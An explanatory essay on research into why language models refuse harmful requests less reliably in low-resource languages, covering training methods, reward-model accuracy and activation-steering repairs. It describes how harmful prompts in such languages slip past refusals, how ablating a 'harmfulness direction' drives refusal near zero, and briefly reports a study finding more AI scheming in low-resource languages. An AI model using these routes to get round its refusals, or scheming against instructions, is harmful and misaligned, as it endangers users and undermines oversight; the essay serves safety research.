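# Whether added safety data helps in languages a model barely understands

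## What low-resource languages are to a model, and how refusal is taught

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting text, one fragment at a time. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants also train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as fraud or making weapons. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, notes that researchers designed most of the methods for this with English in mind. The refusals carry over unevenly to other languages and are least dependable in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from. In tests of three models, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to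 43.9% in low-resource ones.

Researchers disagree about the cause, and much of the disagreement is over which stage of training lets these languages down.

### From raw text to refusals

Training starts with pretraining, in which a developer collects an enormous body of text, largely from the web, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's internal weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Llama 2, which Meta released openly in 2023 and which much of the early work on this subject used, was pretrained on about two trillion tokens. The text isn't labeled to show what a sentence means or which sentences are dangerous. Nearly all of a model's ability in Hausa or Khmer comes from the Hausa and Khmer in that text, plus whatever carries over from other languages. The amount of text in a language used in pretraining is the model's pretraining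 exposure to that language. Developers who want to add a language later can resume the same procedure on new raw text, which is usually called continued pretraining.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but hasn't been trained to answer questions or decline them. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good response, and trains the model to reproduce that response when given the prompt. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but only the response tokens count toward the training loss. For safety, some of the prompts are harmful requests paired with refusals. For example, a prompt might ask how to get into a neighbour's email account without her noticing, and the response might be, "I can't help with reading someone else's mail. If you've lost access to an account of your own, I can help you recover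 it." A good dataset also includes similar-looking prompts that should be answered, such as a question about a forgotten password, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse too much.

Preference training uses comparisons, each with one prompt and two responses, and a person or another model marks the better one. For the email question, the refusal above would be marked better than a reply that explained how to do it.

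The older way to use such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer first trains a reward model, a second language model that gives a single score R to a prompt and a response. If x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, training minimises

−log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score pulls ahead. The assistant then writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant towards whatever scored well. To stop it drifting into odd text that happens to score highly, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward:

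β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π is the probability the assistant now assigns to response y, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage began, and β sets how strict the penalty is. This stage depends on the reward model, which can score responses in a language no better than it understands that language.

Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, does without a reward model. It trains the assistant straight on the comparisons, minimising

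−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

This is the reward model's loss, except that the score is how much more likely the assistant has become to give a response than it was at the start. The method is simpler and takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Its standard form learns only from the responses in the data, whereas reinforcement learning also scores what the assistant itself writes.

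Safety data includes both prompt-response pairs and preferences, and little of it originates in low-resource languages. For example, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, used a translation model to translate HH-RLHF, an English collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, into Hausa, Igbo, Urdu and other languages. Any translation mistakes become part of the training data.

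Researchers then test the trained model on harmful and harmless prompts. Harmful refusal is the share of harmful prompts it refuses, and over-refusal is the share of harmless ones. Harmful refusal means little alone, since a model that refused every message in Swahili would score 100%. Subtracting over-refusal from harmful refusal gives refusal selectivity, in percentage points. A model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones has a selectivity of 80, while one that refuses everything has a selectivity of zero.

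### Which languages count as low-resource

Developers seldom publish how much text in each language a model was trained on, so researchers use the amount of text in that language on the web as a proxy. They usually get this figure from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that supplies a good deal of pretraining text. Common Crawl (2024) calculates each language's share from the main language of every HTML page, using a detector that can identify 160 languages. Languages the detector can't identify have no share of their own, even if many people write them.

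Aziz and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource if it makes up 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) classifies languages by the size of their portions of mC4, a multilingual web corpus. Shen and colleagues use a classification from NLLB, a project that builds translation systems for about 200 languages.

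| Study | Basis | Languages on the low side |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Under 0.1% of Common Crawl | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |
| Nawal and colleagues | Size in mC4 | Igbo, Swahili, Lao, Haitian Creole |
| Shen and colleagues | NLLB's categories | Hausa, Armenian, Igbo, Javanese, Kamba, Halh Mongolian, Luo, Maori, Urdu |

Studies differ on which languages count as low-resource. Aziz and colleagues class Hindi as medium-resource, while Nawal and colleagues class it as higher-resource. PolyRefuse, a widely used set of harmful and harmless prompts, included Polish as an example of a less-resourced language, though Polish is high-resource by the Common Crawl rule. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) objects that only one of PolyRefuse's original 14 languages, Yoruba, is low-resource by standard criteria. A finding about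 "low-resource languages" may therefore be based on languages that a model reads quite well.

Even a single list of low-resource languages can include very different cases. Urdu is the national language of Pakistan, with a large press and a close relative in Hindi, while Kamba is a regional language of Kenya with very little text online. A model may have partly learned Urdu but seen hardly any Kamba. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes an open pretraining corpus that covers more than 1,000 languages, but the corpus's low-resource portions often hold fewer than 20 documents. In 70% of its 1,868 language-script pairs, more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. A model could learn some grammar from these documents, but it would see few of the everyday requests, harmful or otherwise, that people type into a chatbot.

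Web share is also a loose guide to what any one model was trained on. *The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's pretraining data and text in no identified language another 8.4%. The remaining 1.9% covered 26 languages, or about 0.07% each on average, so several languages that are very common on the web were scarce in Llama 2's data. Official figures can also understate how much of a language a model was trained on. Bandarkar and colleagues found that Llama 2 did better on Hindi and Bengali in their native scripts than in Latin letters, although those scripts were supposedly absent from its training data. They suspect that the data contained a fair amount of such text that was not recorded.

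### The discovery of the gap

The problem became widely known in 2023, when Zheng-Xin Yong and co-authors found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, refused far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. *All Languages Matter* (2023) compared four widely used models and found that all four were less safe in every other language tested than in English. Soon afterwards, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same harmful prompts in 18 languages. Excluding irrelevant responses, between 25% and 38% were harmful in the nine low-resource languages, compared with 0% to 2% in the nine high-resource ones. Those models are now several generations old, and the figures matter mainly because later explanations have all tried to account for them.

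Safety research has been slow to follow up in these languages. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and excluded the 28% that were unrelated to language model safety. For 2024, they counted 118 papers on English alone and 35 that included any other language, a gap of 83 papers, compared with five in 2020. Chinese, the second most studied language, received only about a tenth as much attention as English. Languages such as Swahili and Telugu appeared mostly in papers that covered many languages, and Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30.

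This survey excludes the machine-learning conferences, so a survey of other venues might give somewhat different counts. Developers' own reports show a similar pattern, though. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with published system reports. Of these, 20 offered wide multilingual support, but only five reported any multilingual safety training and testing. Meta's report on Llama 3 gave safety-testing results for eight languages, six of them high-resource.

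They also warn that averages can hide poor results in individual languages. In the scores they reworked from *All Languages Matter*, Vicuna, an open model of the time, gave harmless responses 94.0% of the time in English and 18.4% of the time in Bengali, but its average over ten languages was 69.3%.

### Understanding, recognising and writing

A model's refusal rate in a language depends on three abilities. To turn down a harmful prompt in Khmer, the model has to understand what the prompt asks, recognise the request as harmful, and write a coherent reply, in Khmer if that is what the user expects. Any of these can fail without the others, and many studies record only the end result.

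Shen and colleagues partly separated them by sorting responses into harmful, harmless (which recognise the intent and refuse) and irrelevant (which are nonsensical or miss the instruction). The following rate is the share of responses that are relevant, and the harmful rate is the share of those relevant responses that are harmful. For Igbo, GPT-4 had a following rate of 72% and a harmful rate of 38%, so 100 harmful prompts produced about 28 irrelevant responses, 27 harmful ones and 45 refusals. A reader who saw only the harmful rate might think GPT-4 had refused 62 of the prompts, and counting irrelevant responses as safe would raise the number of safe responses from 45 to 73.

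An irrelevant response doesn't show whether the model misread the prompt or understood it but failed to write a usable answer. Nawal and colleagues sort non-harmful answers more finely, separating genuine refusals from language deflections, in which the model declines because it has trouble with the language, and from failures to produce any usable answer.

Comprehension is easier to measure with a test unrelated to safety. Belebele, built by Bandarkar and colleagues, is a reading test in 122 language variants. The model reads a short passage and picks one of four answers to a question about it, so it has to write almost nothing. Fluent speakers translated all 900 questions by hand, which makes scores comparable across languages. Guessing earns 25%, and four of the researchers averaged 97.6% on samples of the English questions. The largest Llama 2 base model scored 90.9% in English and averaged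 47.7% in the other languages. The 7-billion-parameter chat version, the size Shen and colleagues used in their training experiments, scored 58.6% in English and averaged 34.1% in the other languages, not far above guessing.

Bandarkar and colleagues tested the largest Llama 2 chat model on 91 languages. It answered 44.1% of questions correctly in the original language and 57.1% when everything was first machine-translated into English. The questions were the same, so part of the deficit came from difficulty reading the language. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute scores to the amount of pretraining text in a language and to transfer from related languages, but they found the two effects hard to separate.

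Belebele takes its passages from FLORES-200, a collection of the same texts in about 200 languages that researchers use to test translation. FLORES can roughly separate reading from writing, since translating Lao into English mostly tests whether a model understands Lao, while translating English into Lao tests whether it can write Lao. The passages come from news, travel guides and educational writing for children, so a good score on either test doesn't guarantee that a model will understand slang or the vocabulary of a drug deal.

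Nawal and colleagues used more relevant prompts, asking models to summarise in English the goal of each harmful request. Because the summaries are in English, a model's weak writing in Lao or Igbo doesn't lower its score. Four small open models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified 99.2% of the goals when the request was in English and between 10.0% and 48.4% in the four lower-resource languages. The larger and commercial models identified between 60.1% and 94.7% in those languages. "Barely understands" therefore fairly describes some models in some languages but is quite wrong for others.

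Lemofouet and colleagues collect several causes from the literature, including uneven pretraining coverage, poor transfer of safety representations between languages, and a shortage of preference data in native languages. Each suggests a different answer to whether adding safety data helps in a language that a model barely understands. One view is that it helps little, because the model understands too little to learn much from the examples and needs more pretraining text first. Another is that the model already recognises the harm in such prompts but fails to act on it, so the fix is to connect recognition to refusal. The third is that the safety data tried so far was poor, and that better data would work.

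## The view that pretraining is the bottleneck

The case for pretraining as the bottleneck began with Shen and colleagues, who had found that GPT-4 gave far more harmful answers in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Igbo than in Spanish or French. To find out why, they trained an open model on the same safety examples in ten languages and compared how much it improved in each. The model improved less in the low-resource languages, and the researchers concluded that it had been pretrained on too little text in those languages for safety training to work well.

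The experiment's measurements are out of date because it tested the smallest version of Llama 2, from 2023. Papers from 2026 still cite it when they explain why safety training works less well in these languages.

### The founding experiment

Shen and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. This model suits the question well because its chat version scored only a little above guessing on the Belebele reading test in languages other than English. For safety data they used HH-RLHF, translated with the model NLLB-1.3B. The high-resource languages were English, Simplified Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. Each language got the same examples, so none had more safety data than another.

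For mixed-language fine-tuning, the researchers merged the data in all ten languages and trained the model to reproduce ethical responses to harmful prompts. For reinforcement learning, they trained one multilingual reward model on the merged preferences, then used its scores to train the fine-tuned model for 1,000 more steps. They also ran both methods on one language at a time and give full figures for English and Kamba. For comparison, they tested Meta's chat version of Llama 2. It has the same pretraining, but Meta had trained it to follow instructions in general as well as to refuse harmful ones. Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered.

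To test each model, the researchers translated harmful English prompts into the ten languages, translated the replies back into English, and had GPT-4 label each one harmful, harmless or irrelevant. The table gives the average percentage of replies labelled harmful and the fall from the base model in percentage points.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Fall, high-resource | Fall, low-resource |
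|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | | |
| Mixed-language fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 20.0 | 9.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6 | 57.0 | 41.8 | 23.4 |

Before safety training the two groups were only three points apart. Every kind of training then helped the high-resource languages more.

Fine-tuning on English alone cut the harmful rate in English from 86% to 43%. Fine-tuning on Kamba alone didn't lower the rate in Kamba, which went from 74% to 75%, and it barely changed the average for the other low-resource languages.

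Shen and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the model's original weights alone and training a small set of extra ones. To check whether LoRA explained the poor results in low-resource languages, they also fine-tuned all the weights. This made almost no difference, with a low-resource harmful rate of 70.0% rather than 70.6%.

The following rate, the share of replies that were relevant to the prompt, also supports this view. In the base model it was 33.0% in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource ones, so a gap already existed when pretraining ended. In Meta's chat model it rose to 90.8% in high-resource languages such as Spanish and French, but only to 36.8% in low-resource ones such as Hausa and Urdu. A shortage of refusal examples does not easily explain this difference, because the ability that failed to develop was following instructions.

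### Why a reward model at chance cannot teach

Reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning, and Shen and colleagues examined the reward model to find out why. They measured how often it gave the better of two responses the higher score, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Its accuracy was 63.3% in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones. Contrast Instruction, a technique meant to strengthen reward models, raised accuracy a little in the high-resource languages, to 65.9%, but hardly at all in the low-resource ones, where it reached 49.9%, still no better than guessing.

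A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the assistant refuses a harmful prompt with probability p and complies otherwise. Let A be the average score that its refusals receive and B the average score for its compliant answers. Its expected score is

pA + (1 − p)B

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model in whatever direction raises this number. If p = σ(θ), with σ as in the reward model's loss and θ a number that training can adjust, then each small step changes θ in proportion to

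p(1 − p)(A − B)

So the push towards refusing depends on A − B, the margin by which the reward model prefers refusals. When the reward model ranks responses no better than chance, it scores the refusal higher on some prompts and the harmful answer higher on about as many others, and the pushes roughly cancel. Longer training doesn't help, because there is no consistent preference to amplify. The assistant may still change, because replies still get different scores, but only towards whatever the reward model happens to score highly, such as longer replies. After reinforcement learning, the harmful rate was 6 points higher than the base model's in Urdu and 4 points higher in Kamba.

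The argument is sound, but it explains less of this experiment than it seems to. Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, not the base model. Compared with that starting point, it raised the harmful rate by 7.4 points in the low-resource languages and 8.6 points in the high-resource ones. A reward model at chance could explain the increase in the low-resource languages, but not the slightly larger one in the high-resource languages, where the reward model did better than chance. In English, the language with the original untranslated data, the rate went from 52% back up to 63%. Reinforcement learning seems to have gone badly in this experiment regardless of language, so the fine-tuning results are better evidence for the pretraining view.

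Fine-tuning also doesn't need a reward model, so a developer can use it in a language where the reward model is useless.

### From unequal gains to pretraining

Shen and colleagues traced the gap to pretraining by ruling out other causes. The base model was about equally harmful in both groups of languages, so the gap arose during safety training. The safety data was the same in every language, so a shortage of examples in some languages can't be the cause. The remaining difference was how much text the model had seen in each language during pretraining. In a small test that supported this explanation, extra multilingual pretraining slightly lowered the rate of harmful responses.

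Lingfeng Shen, the lead author, and his colleagues write in their paper that the problem "possibly" originates in scarce pretraining data. Shen is firmer in *Low-Resource, High-Risk*, a Johns Hopkins press release from July 2024 that the Association of American Universities republished, where he calls the lack of text during initial training the root issue. But he only hopes that more such text would help, and the team also recommends better alignment techniques for languages with little data.

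The underlying idea is easiest to see in a simple model, which is an illustration and not something that anyone has fitted to data. Let u be the chance that the model understands a harmful prompt, and r the chance that it refuses once it has understood. Then

share of prompts safely refused = u × r

Suppose safety training raises r, the share of understood harmful requests that a model refuses, from 0.5 to 0.9. In a language where u, the share of harmful requests it understands, is 0.9, safe refusals rise from 45% to 81%, a gain of 36 points. In a language where u is 0.3, the same training raises them from 15% to 27%, a gain of only 12 points. Even perfect training, with r at 1, would reach only 30% in the second language. Raising u there from 0.3 to 0.9 while r stayed at 0.5 would add 30 points, so the developer would gain more from teaching the model the language than from teaching it to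 refuse.

This version of the model doesn't fully explain the results above. The harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies, so if every misunderstood prompt drew an irrelevant reply, u would cancel out of the rate. The unequal falls would then mean that r itself rose less in the low-resource languages. The pretraining view can explain that too, but only by adding that the model misunderstands training examples as well as test prompts. Suppose the model learns only from the examples it understands, so that r rises by 0.4 × u instead of by a flat 0.4. Safe refusals then gain about 32 points in the language with u at 0.9 and less than 4 points in the language with u at 0.3. This is the strongest form of the view, because poor comprehension limits the model in both training and testing.

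Safety data could help more than the formula allows, for three reasons. First, understanding comes in degrees, and a model that recognizes the word for "bomb" in a sentence it otherwise can't follow may have understood enough to refuse. Second, a model may refuse a prompt it doesn't understand at all simply because the prompt looks odd, so the rate of safe refusals could exceed u. Third, pretraining doesn't entirely fix u, since safety examples in Igbo are also text in Igbo, though there are far too few of them to teach a language.

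### How well the inference holds

Some of the published figures overstate the gap. Shen and colleagues report that the rate for high-resource languages fell by 23.0 points under fine-tuning, 14.4 under reinforcement learning and 44.8 under Meta's training. Subtracting the final rates from the base rate of 77.4 gives 20.0, 11.4 and 41.8. The published figures are each 3 points too large, as they would be if the final rates had been subtracted from 80.4, the base rate for the low-resource group.

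Their prose contains the opposite error. It gives the low-resource falls as less than 7 points for fine-tuning, zero for reinforcement learning and around 20 for Meta's model, which is consistent with subtracting from 77.4. The correct falls are 9.8, 2.4 and 23.4. Both mistakes widen the gap between the groups. On the correct figures, fine-tuning helped the low-resource languages about half as much as the high-resource ones, but the figures in the prose imply about a third.

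The errors persisted after the preprint. The version Shen and colleagues published in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024 still claims in its abstract that training in low-resource languages brings "minimal improvement". The 2026 position paper discussed below cites that version and repeats the three inflated falls. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites the figures from Shen and colleagues' text, 45% against 20%, as background on what reinforcement learning achieves. The correct figures are 41.8 and 23.4 points, and they apply to only one model.

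Averages over five languages also hide a good deal. These are the harmful rates before and after mixed-language fine-tuning, in order of improvement.

| Language | Group | Base model | After fine-tuning | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 86 | 52 | 34 |
| Spanish | High | 79 | 54 | 25 |
| Hausa | Low | 89 | 69 | 20 |
| Chinese | High | 76 | 59 | 17 |
| Portuguese | High | 76 | 60 | 16 |
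| Igbo | Low | 82 | 70 | 12 |
| Halh Mongolian | Low | 83 | 73 | 10 |
| French | High | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Urdu | Low | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Kamba | Low | 74 | 73 | 1 |

Every high-resource language ended with a rate of 62% or below and every low-resource one with 68% or above, as the pretraining view predicts. But the sizes of the falls overlapped between the two groups. Hausa improved more than Chinese, Portuguese or French, and Urdu improved by only 6 points despite its advantages over Kamba. Small differences between languages may be noise, since most replies were irrelevant and excluded from the calculation, but Hausa's 20-point fall is hard to reconcile with the claim that low-resource safety data achieves almost nothing.

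Some languages in the high-resource group also made up little of Llama 2's pretraining data. *All Languages Matter* gives the shares as 0.13% for Chinese and 0.16% for French, or about 2.6 billion and 3.2 billion of the two trillion tokens, compared with nearly 1.8 trillion for English. Meta's own breakdown lists only languages with a share above 0.005%, or 100 million tokens, according to *MEXA* (2024), a study of how English-centred models handle other languages. The low-resource languages were presumably scarcer than French and Chinese, so exposure did differ between the groups. But English had more than 500 times as much text as French or Chinese, and it also improved the most of any language in the high-resource group. Without English, the average fall in that group is 16.5 points, compared with 9.8 in the low-resource group.

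Comparing the English-only run with the mixed-data run tests more directly whether added safety data helps. Fine-tuning on English data alone barely changed the harmful rate in the low-resource languages. Shen and colleagues report an average of 81.6% after it, but the five values in their full results average 79.6%, less than a point below the base model. With the mixed data, which included each of those languages, the average was 70.6%, or 9.0 points lower than with English alone. For the four high-resource languages other than English, the same change lowered the rate by 12.5 points, from 71.3% to 58.8%.

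That is a much smaller difference between the groups than the headline suggests. The comparison is confounded because the mixed data also contained more examples in total, and some of the benefit in Igbo may have come from Hausa or Spanish data. Even so, the result fits poorly with the conclusion that safety data in low-resource languages brings little or no improvement. The Kamba run supports that conclusion, but Kamba was the worst case of the five, and fine-tuning on Kamba alone is weak evidence of what Hausa data would do for Hausa.

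Meta's chat model had exactly the same pretraining as the models that Shen and colleagues trained, but its harmful rate in the low-resource languages was 57.0%, well below the 70.6% they reached with fine-tuning. Something in Meta's later training accounts for the difference. Pretraining may limit how safe a model can become in Hausa or Igbo, but the models in this experiment had not reached that limit.

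Finally, the argument by elimination doesn't rule out poor safety data. The researchers gave each language the same amount of data, but not of the same quality, since a translation model is likely to write worse Kamba than Spanish. They acknowledge that translation errors may have affected their evaluation and that they had no budget for high-quality human checks, but they don't consider that such errors could also have weakened the training data. Low-resource languages have little pretraining text and poor machine translation for much the same reason, so an experiment that uses machine-translated safety data can't easily separate the effects of the two.

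### The claim in 2026

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) generalize the finding in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that a "pre-training bottleneck" makes later safety training structurally ineffective in low-resource languages, and that developers should build safety in during pretraining, guided by the communities who speak those languages.

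Lucas and colleagues base their paper on a systematic review of 207 studies, of which only 18 evaluated low-resource languages in any meaningful way. The argument for the bottleneck relies on far fewer. It has three steps: base models show no gap, alignment training creates one, and reward models perform at chance in low-resource languages. The numbers for all three come from the Llama 2 experiment. They report reward-model accuracy of 63–66% in high-resource languages and 49–50% in low-resource ones. These ranges match the two versions of the one reward model described above, with and without Contrast Instruction, although they look like ranges across several studies. In their table of key figures, Lucas and colleagues attribute the 49–50% to the Llama 2 experiment alone, and in their impact statement they say that this figure rests primarily on a single source and needs independent replication.

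Lucas and colleagues are less careful elsewhere. They write that reward models score at chance in low-resource languages "regardless of model scale", although the experiment tested only one size, 7 billion parameters. They credit a 2.4% improvement from multilingual reinforcement learning to a different paper, but the number matches the fall from 80.4 to 78.0 in the Llama 2 experiment, and they attribute it to that experiment in their own table of results. In the slides for their conference talk, they describe the reward model's output as a "coin flip" signal without mentioning that the result is an average over five languages for one model.

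Beside the accuracy figures in the main text, they cite a second source, *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), but it doesn't supply the missing replication. *M-RewardBench* tested about two dozen reward models on translated preference data in 23 languages, none of them among the five low-resource languages in the Llama 2 experiment. The lowest score any of the ten best models got in any language was 57.5%, in Persian. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge of responses, scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. The models did do better in high-resource languages, but they also did better when the translations were better.

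Gureja and colleagues lend some support to the idea that resources matter, but they also show that stronger reward models can score well above chance outside English. Their results don't show whether any of those models would do better than chance in Hausa or Kamba. This also limits one of the tests that Lucas and colleagues say could refute their bottleneck claim, which is whether a reward model trained only on high-resource data can match its high-resource accuracy on the low-resource part of *M-RewardBench*. A model could pass that test without being tested on the languages behind the original figure.

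A more basic problem is that the source Lucas and colleagues cite for their opening example can't support it. They state that GPT-5 will produce ethnic slurs and conspiracy theories in Javanese that it refuses to write in English, and that it refuses to answer a Javanese-speaking student who asks about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia. For both claims they cite the 2024 paper on the Llama 2 experiment, by Shen and colleagues. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, two years after Shen and colleagues had finished their tests of GPT-4, so those tests can't be evidence about GPT-5. A few pages later, Lucas and colleagues make the same claims about GPT-4, with the same citation.

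The example would still be unsupported if it named GPT-4 instead. The tests of GPT-4 used only harmful prompts, so they couldn't have shown the model refusing an innocent question about history. They also didn't include English. The 1% figure that Lucas and colleagues give for harmful content in English is an average over nine other high-resource languages, including Chinese and Turkish. GPT-5 may well behave as Lucas and colleagues describe, but it would have to be tested to show that.

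The proposed remedy also has less to do with pretraining than its proponents suggest. They recommend "safety context distillation", in which a developer collects the safer answers a model gives when a safety instruction precedes the prompt, then trains a model to answer that way without the instruction. They say that doing this during pretraining reduces harm by 78% to 89%, and cite *Aya Model* (2024), which describes an open multilingual assistant. But the Aya researchers applied the method during instruction tuning, after pretraining, and reported that it improved safety across all languages. This is evidence that later training can work. Pretraining may still deserve some of the credit, since the researchers chose a base model that was pretrained on an unusually large number of languages. But the result doesn't support a contrast between safety training that fails after pretraining and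 safety training that succeeds during it.

Lucas and colleagues offer one new piece of evidence, from dialects of English. They tested 20 safety classifiers, programs that label text as harmful or harmless, on standard American English and 50 other dialects. This comparison avoids several of the usual complications, because dialects share most of their pretraining text with the standard language and nobody has to translate between scripts or unrelated languages. Without further training, the strongest classifier was right 82.8% of the time on standard American English, 67.1% on average across the dialects, and 55.6% on White Zimbabwean English, the worst case. Fine-tuning on dialect data brought accuracy to 97.4% and cut the average gap to 0.2 points or less. In six dialect communities, though, the classifiers still missed harmful content more often, by 5.6 to 6.4 points.

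They read that remaining difference as proof that alignment can't fully make up for what pretraining lacked. But most of the result counts against the pretraining view, because fine-tuning on suitable data removed nearly all of a gap of almost 16 points. They also attribute the remainder to "the alignment objective", which is a fault in the later training, not in pretraining. A classifier that already reads English is a poor proxy for a model that barely understands Kamba. The experiment fits the u × r model where u is high and added data helps a lot, but it doesn't test cases where u is low, which is where the pretraining view makes its distinctive claim.

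The same explanation now appears in work on other kinds of misbehaviour. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) found higher average scores for scheming, which roughly means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with instructions, in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The researchers suggest that safety training generalises less well where pretraining coverage is thin, and that mistakes in translating their test instructions may also have contributed. The finding is a correlation, and an experiment to settle its cause would have to vary the pretraining text and the safety data separately. The original Llama 2 study did this only in its small test of extra pretraining.

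## The view that models recognise the harm but do not refuse

A model may answer a harmful request in Khmer because it understands too little of the request to detect the harm, as the pretraining view holds, or because it detects the harm but does not refuse. To distinguish between these explanations, Aziz and colleagues examined the internal activity of three models as they processed prompts in 23 languages. Harmful and harmless prompts usually remained distinguishable inside the model, even in languages where it seldom refused. If this internal difference represents harm, a developer may need very little safety data in Khmer to connect it to refusal.

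### How to score a prompt for harmfulness

The three models were Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, Gemma 2 9B from Google and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, all chat assistants from 2024 and small by current standards. As a prompt passes through the model, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Aziz and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt because it can carry information about everything before it.

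They ran harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, including English, Russian and Japanese, and averaged the activations of each group at a given layer. If μ_H is the average for harmful prompts and μ_N the average for harmless ones, the harmfulness direction is

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1, so it records only which way activations move when a prompt is harmful. A new prompt x with activation h(x) gets the harmfulness score

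s(x) = h(x) · v

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. No Swahili or Khmer goes into v. If the score still separates harmful from harmless prompts in Swahili, the model must be encoding some of the same difference there.

A score like this could also track something that plays no part in refusal. To check, the researchers removed the direction as the model read and wrote, replacing each activation h with

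h − (h · v) v

This sets the score to zero and leaves the rest of the activation alone. When they removed it in the middle layers, refusal of harmful prompts in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Removal in other layers had much less effect. For the later tests, they used the layer where removal reduced refusal most.

They also added the direction, turning h into h + λv, where λ sets its strength, and the models refused more often. This is weaker evidence of recognition, because Andy Arditi and co-authors found in 2024 that adding such a direction also makes models refuse harmless prompts.

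### Lower scores in low-resource languages

For the main test, Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse with Google Translate, which gave them 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each reply was a refusal. Refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so their refusals weren't simply random. Qwen had the steepest fall between high- and low-resource languages, from 85.6% to 28.8%. Llama fell from 83.5% to 32.5%, and Gemma from 94.5% to 70.3%.

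The researchers then measured how well the harmfulness score separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most languages came out above 0.85, including some in which the model refused few harmful prompts, and even the lowest values were well above 0.5. Other studies find much less in common between languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), for example, reports that harmful prompts in four African languages mostly kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal.

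Models may fail to refuse harmful prompts in low-resource languages, even when they can separate them from harmless ones, because the harmful prompts score too low. Aziz and colleagues found that these prompts scored lower on average than harmful prompts in high-resource languages. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high when all of them fall. Suppose harmful prompts in English score about 10, harmless ones score about 2, and the model tends to refuse above 6. If harmful prompts in Swahili score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the model refuses neither. Consistent with this, Qwen needed a larger λ to reach its peak refusal rate in lower-resource languages.

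In the u × r model, this means that the models understand more harmful prompts than their refusal rates suggest, but refuse fewer of the ones they understand. Safety training could then help a lot without more pretraining.

### A repair with 64 examples

Aziz and colleagues used the low scores to design a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It has three steps:

1. They compute one harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and reduce every activation to its position along the ten dimensions these directions span. A simple classifier then learns to tell harmful from harmless prompts using those ten numbers. Its training data is 200 prompts of each kind in each high-resource language.
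2. They add 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language to the classifier's training data, and choose the threshold above which a prompt counts as harmful.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the classifier labels it. If the label is harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction to the activation, which pushes the model towards refusing. If the label is harmless, the method removes the direction.

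They also tried the method without the target-language examples in the second step. The table gives average refusal selectivity (harmful refusal minus over-refusal) across the six low-resource languages.

| Model | No repair | High-resource data only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

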